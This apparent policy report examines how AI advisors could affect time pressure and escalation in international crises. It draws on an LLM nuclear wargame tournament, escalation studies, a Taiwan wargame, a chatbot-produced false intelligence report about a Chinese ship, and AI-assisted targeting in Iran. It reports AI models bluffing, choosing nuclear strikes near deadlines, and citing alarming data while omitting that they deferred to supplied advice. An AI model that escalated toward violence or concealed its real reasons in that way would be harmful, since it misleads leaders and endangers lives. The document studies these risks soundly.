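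*International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* covers 895 cases in which a government faced a foreign policy crisis. It finds that democracies and other states behaved much alike in the opening stages, when reactions to the triggering event dominated, and that differences appeared only as the crisis went on. One possible reason is that legislatures, the press and rival politicians need time to influence a decision. If so, a crisis that ended within the first day or two would give them little chance.

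Quick replies do not always lead to war. *Timing Is Everything* (Klinenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses records of the conflict between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017 at five-minute intervals. Each side tended to answer an attack within a day, but the violence usually died down after a few days and stayed below the level of the war that followed 7 October 2023. These opponents had years of experience with each other's replies, which two governments in a new crisis would lack. The paper also shows that daily totals can give misleading estimates of who is reacting to whom, because several exchanges can take place within one day. Daily records therefore reveal less about cause and effect when a crisis moves faster.

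### Twenty-one nuclear crises between AI models

The most detailed evidence about AI models comes from a tournament run by Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. One fictional state had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a larger army.

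In each turn the two sides moved at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention, and then chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The models could therefore bluff, and each could check how closely its opponent's recent actions had matched its announcements.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, to which Payne gave values between −95 and 1000. They saw only the descriptions of the actions, so they could not pick a number.

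| Value | Type of action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return of all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps without nuclear weapons, from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
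| 575 and 725 | Wider nuclear attacks |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy major cities, then a final warning |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war, with attacks on the capital and population centres |

The values rank the actions but do not measure how bad they are, so 350 is not twice as severe as 175. A higher value does not always mean that more weapons have gone off, since an action at 725 involves several nuclear strikes while one at 850 is a threat.

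Nine of the 21 games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. They concerned the loyalty of allies or a shift in power between the two states. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. These games involved a contest for mineral deposits, fear of a nuclear first strike, the survival of a regime, or a standoff like the ones over Berlin. A side could win at any time by gaining a large enough lead in territory. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the deadline won.

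GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. In the open-ended games, it lost all four of its matches against other models, and the median of the highest level it reached in each game was 175, the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight matches, and that median rose to 900, midway between the threat to destroy cities and the final warning. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of the open-ended ones. In one contest for minerals, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

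| Model | Wins against other models, open-ended | Wins against other models, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines hardly changed the average level of Claude's and Gemini's actions, which were already aggressive without one. The tournament shows that one model was restrained only while it had plenty of turns left, but not that deadlines make AI models in general more warlike. A government that tested such a model in slow exercises would conclude that it was cautious, and might learn only during a crisis that its caution depended on having time.

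GPT-5.2's opponents made the same mistake. In one standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat, and inferred that its rival's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike, at 850, and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats, just before GPT-5.2 launched the attacks that ended those games. Part of an AI advisor's job is to predict what the rival will do, and these games suggest that predictions based on earlier behaviour become least reliable near a deadline, when leaders are likely to want them most.

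No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. When a model de-escalated, it used less force but gave nothing up. Threats did not often make opponents give way either. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated about a quarter of the time. The 1962 crisis, by contrast, ended because each side gave up something the other wanted.

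### How far to trust the tournament

The rules partly explain this behaviour. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory from the other, and territory decided the winner. A model that made a concession would therefore normally lose ground, and it could not trade the concession for one from its opponent. Kennedy and Khrushchev could both benefit from trading a promise and some old missiles for a peaceful end, but the game did not allow such a deal.

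The rules also produced both of the all-out nuclear wars attributed to GPT-5.2. To represent technical failures and misunderstandings, any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of being raised one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. GPT-5.2 chose the final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised both to all-out nuclear war (1000). Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game about a feared first strike. Counting the actions GPT-5.2 chose in its two accidents, rather than the results, lowers its median peak under a deadline from 900 to no less than about 790. The increase under a deadline is then smaller, but it still goes from deploying nuclear weapons to using them or threatening cities.

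A more serious problem is that the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. The open-ended scenarios were about prestige and alliances. In the first-strike scenario, both players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the regime-survival scenario, they were told to consider all options. GPT-5.2 might have escalated in those two scenarios even with unlimited turns. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough to suggest that the deadline was the cause. His best evidence is a remark that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, but he gives no figures for those rounds. A better test would run each scenario many times, with and without a time limit.

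Twelve matches is also a very small sample. GPT-5.2 won six and lost six, and its losses included all four open-ended matches. If the deadline had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about 3%. The mix of opponents also differed, since GPT-5.2 played three of its four open-ended matches against Claude, the strongest player overall, and five of its eight deadline matches against Gemini, the weakest. But GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended matches against Claude and won all three with a deadline, so the mix of opponents cannot fully explain the difference.

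Payne suggests that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. This may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid violence up to a threshold, but certain defeat could override that restraint. Even its nuclear attacks came with assurances that they would strike only military targets. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this explanation.

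Newer models have since replaced all three, so their personalities, as Payne calls them, are of little use for judging a system that a government might buy today. But a newer model's caution might also depend on a deadline, and this is easy to test because Payne has published the simulation's code.

### Short of time or short of turns

The two experiments tested different kinds of time pressure, so their results shouldn't be combined into a single finding that time pressure makes both people and AI models more aggressive. The hurried Americans had less time to think about a single decision. GPT-5.2 went through the same assessment, prediction and choice in every turn, whether the game had 12 turns or 40, but the deadline left it no later turns in which to recover.

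In an open-ended game, a side that is losing can hope to do better later, and a side that escalates has to live with the reply. Neither is true on the last turn. This is a familiar problem in game theory, where cooperation tends to break down once players know which round is the last. Real deadlines are rarely so final. After an ultimatum expires, both governments still exist, and whoever used force has to face retaliation, allies and voters. The tournament therefore probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary deadline. It most closely resembles a crisis in which a leader expects to lose power or be killed if he backs down.

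| | Hurried people | GPT-5.2 with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit reduced | Seconds in which to think | Turns left to recover |
| Alternative for comparison | At least 30 seconds of reflection | Up to 40 turns |
| Measure of force | Choice of an air strike | Median peak on the ladder |
| Result | Probability rose from 21% to 28% | Median peak rose from 175 to 900 |
| Main doubt | No group chose its own pace | Each deadline came with its own story |

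The sizes of the two effects cannot be compared because one is a probability and the other is a position on a ladder. People also did not play Payne's game, so it is unclear whether they would have done better than GPT-5.2 on the last turn of a contest they were about to lose. Given the scoring, they might well have done the same.

If hurried leaders become harsher because they fall back on their first reaction, an AI advisor that sets out the alternatives within a minute could give them some of the benefit the slow group had, provided they take a little time to read it. If a deadline makes force attractive because waiting means losing, faster analysis won't help, and good analysis may make things worse. On the last turn of the minerals game, GPT-5.2's reasoning was sound under the rules it had, and it won. An advisor that is loyal to its government and understands the situation well could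 recommend escalation for the same reason. Leaders who wanted different advice would have to change the deadline or tell the advisor to consider goals besides winning.

### How much instructions can change

Worries about aggressive AI advice predate Payne's tournament. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which a single language model played eight countries over 14 days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* recounts that all five models they tried, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated early, and none reduced the level of conflict over the course of a simulation. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, which is at least consistent with Payne's idea about where GPT-5.2's restraint came from.

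Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had language models and national security experts respond to the same crisis scenario between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small differences in framing had a large effect on them. Neither study compared crises with and without a deadline, and the models in both are now several generations old, but the point about framing remains useful.

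*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* tested ways that an official without technical skills could make a model escalate less. Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to write down some private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, which had been rare. A similar instruction to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28%, while a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

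Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that a high escalation score comes partly from careless set-up, and a ministry would presumably take more care than a researcher who wants to see how a model behaves by default. But they tested only one model, with ten runs for each change, from a neutral starting point and without comparing deadlines. Conflict still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. They also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved what they wanted, so the calmer versions may have conceded too much.

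If fifty words about de-escalation can more than halve a model's aggression, a few words about time running out may raise it. In a real crisis, the officials who write the prompts will be under pressure themselves, and they will pass on whatever deadline they believe in. If they are wrong about it, the advisor will probably reason well from a false premise. Asking the same question with a longer deadline, or with none, would show them how much the advice depends on it.

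### A cautious adviser in the Taiwan Strait

A crisis can end badly even when the escalation score is low. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a wargame that George Mason University held in December 2023. In the scenario, an American destroyer breaks down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels surround it. Nine people played the senior officials who prepare options for the president, and GPT-4, without special training, played the same nine roles separately. Staff members played China and responded to each team's moves separately. The game had three turns of about 40 minutes each, including 30 minutes for discussion.

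GPT-4 recommended avoiding offensive action and keeping communication channels with China open. When China blocked trade routes, GPT-4 relied mainly on diplomacy. The human team authorised lethal force if it was necessary to reach the ship, sent the navy to escort merchant vessels, and imposed heavy sanctions. It also told China that the United States would defend the main island of Taiwan. The Chinese side pulled back its forces and resumed contact when it faced the human team, but when it faced GPT-4, it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, and kept up its blockade in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan itself.

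The players on the Chinese side had concluded that GPT-4's America lacked commitment. GPT-5.2 had the same problem in Payne's open-ended games, where its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Its stronger nuclear forces did not help, because its opponents did not expect it to use them. Evidence from real crises offers some support for the idea that restraint needs to be backed by visible strength. Beardsley and colleagues found that states with high military spending or many allies were more likely to get a non-violent reply to a non-violent challenge.

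This is weak evidence for advising leaders to be tougher. The Taiwan game was played only once, with Americans playing China, and those players were not fully separated from the human team's discussions. GPT-4 also ignored some of the questions it was asked. The human team's approach was risky. The team had privately decided not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, and its threats might have led to a war at sea if the Chinese side had answered them in kind. Toughness worked against these opponents in this game, but one game is not enough to estimate how often it would have ended badly.

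The two teams also used their half-hours differently. In each turn, GPT-4 addressed almost every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign to explain American actions to the public. The people concentrated on the few issues they thought most pressing and overlooked these measures. They said afterwards that if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested such measures, they would probably have considered them and often adopted them.

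## Where AI advice saves time, and what the saved time is spent on

An AI advisor saves time mainly on the work that officials do before their leaders decide. Saving a few minutes could greatly extend the time a president has to think during a missile attack, but it would matter little in a naval confrontation that lasts two weeks. Checking the system's output takes up some of the saved time, and the rest does not automatically go to the leaders. Analysts may use it to write longer reports, and commanders may use it to act sooner.

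### From sensor to leader

Suppose a rival starts moving missile launchers out of their base. AI could shorten each step between the first satellite image and the leaders' discussion, but by very different amounts.

AI helps least with collection, because satellites still have to pass overhead and aircraft still have to fly. AI can suggest where to look next, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) adds that it can pick out unusual sensor readings that point to broken equipment.

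AI saves analysts much more time once the data has arrived. A model can translate an intercepted phone call in seconds and sort thousands of images in the time an analyst needs for a few. People still have to review the hard cases, such as a phrase that could be a threat or a boast.

Fusion, the intelligence term for combining images, messages and other evidence into one account, involves a lot of clerical work. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes operations centres where staff officers still type in information by hand or read it out over secure phones. The American nuclear command system used floppy disks until 2019. Ordinary software could save some of this time without making any judgement about the enemy. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to go further, with technology that would bring together satellite, radar and other intelligence and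 find connections that analysts might miss. Finding these connections is more useful than speeding up data entry, but it is also riskier because analysts could mistake a false connection for a true one.

Forecasting can also give leaders time by warning them earlier. If a system correctly warns on Monday that a rival will mass its troops the following Monday, the government gains a week, more than any improvement in staff work could save. In 1962, more than six weeks passed without a U-2 photographing western Cuba before a flight found the missiles there. A forecast that persuaded officials to risk a flight there in late September might have given Kennedy more time than any speed-up in reading the film.

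But a forecast of what another government will do is also the hardest output to trust. That government's leaders may not have decided yet, and if they have, they have reasons to hide their decision. There are few past crises to learn from, and most have little in common with a confrontation between nuclear powers.

A model can draft a list of options in a minute, along with the legal and logistical research for each, but reading them takes longer. At 250 words a minute, a leader would need 80 minutes to read twenty options of a thousand words each, not counting the time to debate them.

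| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Choosing where to look, spotting faulty sensors | Satellite passes, flights, bad weather |
| Translation and image reading | Most of the routine work | Ambiguous phrases, unfamiliar objects |
| Fusion | Retyping, matching and cross-referencing | Deciding which of two conflicting sources to believe |
| Forecasting | The delay before anyone notices a threat | Finding out whether the rival has decided |
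| Listing options | First drafts and background research | Reading, arguing and choosing |

### Minutes in a nuclear warning

The best case for using AI to gain time is in nuclear warning, because an intercontinental ballistic missile takes at most half an hour to reach its target. In a public debate reported by Breaking Defense, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon and congressional official, argued that every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves one less minute to decide whether to fire back. If computers can recognise patterns, classify objects and determine flight paths more quickly, she said, they can "expand the decision space" for the human who decides. Neither she nor her opponent, Paul Scharre, wanted a computer to make the decision itself.

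The president gets only part of the half-hour. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning. The following breakdown uses invented figures that leave the same six minutes, and it assumes the president wants to be able to launch before the incoming missiles land.

| Illustrative step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
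| Detecting the launch | 2 | 2 |
| Assessing and confirming it | 7 | 3 |
| Reaching the president and advisers | 5 | 5 |
| Sending and carrying out an order | 10 | 10 |
| **Left to decide, 30-minute flight** | **6** | **10** |
| **Left to decide, 15-minute flight** | **none** | **none** |

Saving four minutes gives the president two-thirds more time here, though it would have made little difference in the 288 hours of the Cuban missile crisis. It would not help against a missile fired from much closer, because the other steps already take longer than the flight.

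Any time saved would have to come from the assessment, and some tools for this are under development. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. She notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. A system that quickly traced an alarm to a broken sensor would help more than an extra four minutes, because the president would no longer have a decision to make.

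Detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a system classifies 99% of real attacks and 99% of harmless events correctly, and let *p* be the chance of an attack before the system gives its result. If it then reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is:

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

On a quiet day, when *p* might be one in a thousand, the result is about 9%, so the alarm is probably false. In a severe crisis, when leaders might put *p* at one in ten, it is about 92%. The sensor data could be identical on both days, since the difference comes from the political situation. Agahi warns that an AI system may lack this context, and the president would need the extra minutes to judge it.

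Scharre objected in the debate that nobody has data on nuclear war from which a system could learn. He argued that AI copes badly with situations outside its training data, so a warning system might perform well for years in peacetime and fail in the first real crisis, after its operators had learned to trust it. His general claim about AI has held up poorly, since current models solve many problems that are new to them. It also applies less to classifying missiles, because militaries have recorded many test launches. But no one can test a warning system on a real nuclear attack. A government could estimate the 99% in the example only from simulations, which may leave out whatever makes the real attack unusual.

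For now, the time savings from AI advice are mostly a proposal. In a June 2026 reassessment, Scharre and Depp found nuclear uses of AI "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work has continued, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Most practical experience with AI comes from conventional operations, such as the war with Iran.

### The time it takes to check

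AI advice can also slow leaders down. Chivvis and Kavanagh reached this conclusion after taking a group of technology and regional experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The group was offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the human specialists at the table. The assistant's advice became one more opinion to discuss, and the group had to be convinced to trust it, as with any other.

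AI sorts data, but it also produces new material that officials have to weigh and authenticate. The Taiwan scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Analysts would need time to establish that it was false, and by then the public and Congress might already be demanding a tougher response and pressing leaders to act sooner.

In one version of the crisis, American intelligence suggested that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed the human. The experts also could not tell whether a Chinese move came from a person or a machine, or whether an aggressive step was a decision or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh think people would naturally tend to treat such a step as deliberate. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an AI-enabled weapon had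 accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

This was one workshop with an imaginary assistant, and Chivvis and Kavanagh do not report how much time participants lost. Some of the delay would happen only once, because a cabinet that had used the same system in exercises for two years would already know how it worked. They recommend that kind of training. Other questions would arise with every recommendation, because a generally reliable system can still be wrong in a particular case.

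An assistant that attacks the group's favourite plan, or raises an option nobody has mentioned, also takes up time, but it may improve the decision. Chivvis and Kavanagh think it could weaken anchoring, the habit of fixating on whichever option came up first. Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike and needed several days to move away from it.

Whether AI saves time overall depends on how long its work takes to check. Imagine an assessment that takes analysts ten hours and an AI system ten minutes. If a careful check takes four hours, the government saves nearly six. If the system gives no usable sources, the checker has to redo the work and the saving disappears. Skipping the check saves almost ten hours, and is most tempting when a deadline is close.

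### When people rely on the advice

A survey experiment with 113 participants tested what happens when an AI assessment contradicts the evidence people can see for themselves. In each of five imaginary crises, participants had one minute and 45 seconds to review 25 warning indicators and decide whether the United States should strike North Korea before North Korea launched nuclear weapons. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI model trained on military data, though the researcher had manipulated it.

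The first four crises served as practice, and participants learned after each one whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI advice was reliable throughout. For another, it failed badly once, reporting a high risk when the indicators were plainly low. In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. This put participants in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false.

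With no AI advice, 8.8% of participants launched a nuclear strike, compared with 31.4% of those whose AI had always been right. Seeing the AI fail once in training was enough to make participants look at the evidence again, and 9.1% of that group launched a strike, almost the same as without advice.

The groups were small. The percentages fit 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so the effect is a difference of about eight people. Two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a supposed human expert, so people may have been deferring to a confident adviser of any kind. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether hurry made people rely on the AI more.

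Reliance on AI advice could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis than in the survey. Leaders facing nuclear war would presumably try harder than survey respondents, which could make them rely on it less. But they would also be under far more stress and unable to read the thousands of indicators themselves, and their system might have been right for years instead of four times in a row.

The same experiment gives governments a reason for caution about having one AI system check another to save time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, went through the crises ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither launched in the final crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice as a reason and described the warning data itself as alarming. Someone who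 read only those explanations would think that two systems had independently found the same danger. A checking system is more useful if it works from the original data without seeing the first system's answer, though two models with similar training may still make the same mistake.

### More options on paper, fewer in the room

Leaders may seriously consider fewer options even when a tool lists them quickly. Planners use forecasting to estimate how likely near-term events are, and foresight to explore and prepare for surprising futures. A generative model can write a detailed story about the future and attach a probability to it, and readers may then mistake an imagined scenario for a prediction.

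Detail also makes some futures easier to picture than others. An hour-by-hour account of a nuclear exchange, with named bases and casualty figures, is more memorable than an account of a return to inconclusive talks. If planners read dozens of these nuclear accounts, nuclear use may begin to look like a normal option. Similarly, a model asked to explain an ambiguous troop movement will usually produce a coherent answer, and the most coherent answer often attributes to the rival a purpose it may not have.

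Social pressure could then keep an intelligence analyst who disagreed with the AI from speaking up, especially if time was short. One expert in the Taiwan workshop compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that the AI may effectively run the process even if a human stays in it.

The argument that AI advice narrows the options leaders consider rests mostly on what psychologists know about human judgement and on fictional scenarios. Nobody seems to have measured whether a cabinet considers fewer options with an AI advisor than without one. The wargame about a stranded American destroyer is evidence against narrowing, since GPT-4 covered measures that the human team had overlooked. The effect probably depends largely on what officials request. A ranked list encourages people to discuss whatever is at the top, but an official can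 keep the discussion open by asking the same system for three harmless explanations of a rival's move, or for the best case against the favoured plan.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and all other published accounts rely on their article.

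An analyst at US Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the result in the usual format for such reports, which officers were used to trusting, and circulated it.

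Officials looked more deeply into the report "only just before the planned operation," according to CNN's account, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces. By then, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, according to two of the four sources, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. The officials discovered that the analyst had produced the report with AI and that the chatbot had got the material wrong. They called off the operation before anyone boarded, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

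The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the error, but CNN's wording indicates that the analyst wrote the report and other officials caught the error. The accounts do not say what made those officials look again, how many hours had passed since the report went out, or how close the boarding team was to leaving. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer its questions.

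One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second remark is a guess about what China would have done. Boarding the ship would very likely have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but the two governments might have settled it with an apology. The account also comes from four anonymous sources, and governments received false intelligence long before chatbots existed.

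AI probably saved the analyst hours of research and writing, but nobody used those hours to check the claim before the report went out. The military then began preparing to act on it. The error came to light because aircraft and boarding teams need time to get ready. Slow execution had likewise protected Kennedy from acting on his first idea.

An earlier check would probably have carried little risk, because cargo ships are slow and American forces in the region could have followed this one while someone reread the manifest. If the ship was about to reach port, there was a real deadline, but the published accounts do not mention one.

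Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, had described the underlying danger a few months earlier, in a September 2025 article on nuclear decisions for the Arms Control Association. He argued that analysts far from the nuclear command system might use generative AI, and that their output could end up in assessments for leaders who did not know AI had shaped them. In a real crisis there might be no time to ask. The officials in the Chinese ship case did have time, but they first had to notice a reason to ask.

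CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but officials will also use them more. If the error rate falls to a tenth while the number of AI-assisted reports grows a hundredfold, ten times as many false reports will circulate.

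### Who keeps the saved hours

Suppose staff used to need 24 hours to prepare the papers for a decision and now, with AI advice, need four. If the leaders get the papers early and still meet at the planned time, they gain 20 hours to read, argue and sleep. If the staff keep their old deadline and use the extra time for more work, the leaders get a longer dossier but no extra time. If everyone decides as soon as the papers are ready, the decision comes 20 hours sooner, and the leaders have no more time to think than before.

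Much therefore depends on what prompts the decision. In October 1962, General Taylor wanted two or three more days of photography before any attack. Incomplete intelligence gave even those who favoured a strike a respectable reason to wait. If the dossier had been complete on the first evening, anyone who wanted to wait would have had to defend waiting for its own sake to colleagues who thought the missiles were getting more dangerous every day.

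More analysis can be a good use of the saved time. An hour spent on the ship's manifest would have been more useful than an hour of general reflection. But analysis has no natural end when a system can always produce another scenario, and leaders may keep asking for more to postpone a choice they dislike.

The American military openly wants to act faster. According to CNN's reporting in The Jerusalem Post, it is adopting AI rapidly because the technology can speed up battlefield decisions, such as which targets to strike and which forces to move. Officials add that the United States must not fall behind an opponent such as China. Schuler reports that the strategy Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force, with decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

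Those aims are reasonable in a battle, but they may also influence the advice that reaches a president. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems, which would give the Defense Department more influence over crisis decisions. A State Department system might focus more on finding out what the other side could accept. If an organisation that values speed builds the president's AI advisor, the designers may treat a quick decision as a success without asking whether the president needed to decide that day.

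### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran is the clearest example of saved time leading to faster action. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that the AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Before the war, Maven had let about twenty people do targeting work that once took more than two thousand. As a rough calculation, two thousand people working round the clock for a day on a thousand targets could give each target 48 hours of human work, while twenty people could give it 29 minutes. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets in Iran, and planners had probably prepared many of them before the war began, so the actual time per target could be much longer. The military could have used the time saved to check each target more carefully, but the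 pace of the strikes suggests that it mostly used it to hit more targets.

A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab. According to Agahi, it killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

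The role of AI in that strike is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

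Old intelligence might have led a targeting cell with no computers to hit the same building. But if someone had already recorded that it was a school, the failure was in checking, which takes people and time. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

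## How a fast rival affects the incentive to strike first

A government that might one day face a campaign as fast as the American strikes on Iran has a reason to attack its rival first if such a campaign would leave it very little force to fight back. Such pre-emption can start a war that neither side wants, even if the AI advisors on both sides are accurate and loyal. But speed can also remove the reason to pre-empt, because a surprise attack gains little against a rival that can respond immediately.

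### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the problem with a story. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply until two rational players attacked each other.

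For one leader, the decision comes down to a comparison. Let *P* be the value of peace, *F* the value of striking first and *S* the value of being struck first. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will strike if the leader waits. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*P* + *pS*, and striking is worth *F*, so striking is better when:

*p* > (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 0 to a leader and being struck first is worth −100. Striking first is worth −60, because war is terrible even for the side that starts it. She should then strike only if she thinks the chance of an attack is above 60%. Now suppose AI lets her forces find and destroy most of the rival's missiles before launch, which raises the value of striking first to −20. The threshold falls to 20%. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 30% would have waited before but would strike now, even though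 her rival is no more hostile.

| Illustrative case | Peace | Striking first | Being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow first strike | 0 | −60 | −100 | 60% |
| Fast first strike | 0 | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| Fast first strike, and peace means a costly retreat | −15 | −20 | −100 | about 6% |

In the last row, peace has become unattractive, as it was for GPT-5.2 when it was about to lose a game with a deadline. Even a slight fear that the rival will attack is then enough to justify attacking first.

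In the formula, a side that attacks always strikes first. In the book version of his analysis, Schelling (1980) also allows for simultaneous attacks. He assigns a value of 1 to peace, 0 to a simultaneous attack, *h* to a successful surprise attack and −*h* to being surprised. The threshold is then 1 − *h*, so if speed raises *h* from 0.5 to 0.9, it falls from 50% to 10%.

### How fear feeds on fear

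Schelling's answer to his own question was partly reassuring. He found that between players who calculate, mutual fear either adds nothing to the risk of attack or leads straight to war. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, both sides know this, and the threshold for striking first is 50%. Each side can see that the risk is too small to justify an attack and that its rival sees this too, so the risk stays at 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, the other strikes to forestall it, and the first side, expecting this, strikes too.

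Two governments with good AI advisors might behave much like Schelling's calculating players. Their advisors would not panic, and could help nervous leaders avoid escalating suspicion. But a small change in an estimate could also turn a calm crisis into war. If both advisors recommended attacking once the estimated chance of a rival attack passed 20%, they would recommend waiting at 19% and attacking at 21%, and nobody can estimate a rival's intentions that precisely. The calm outcome in Schelling's analysis also requires each side to know how likely the other is to attack by mistake, which is hard to know about a foreign government and its software.

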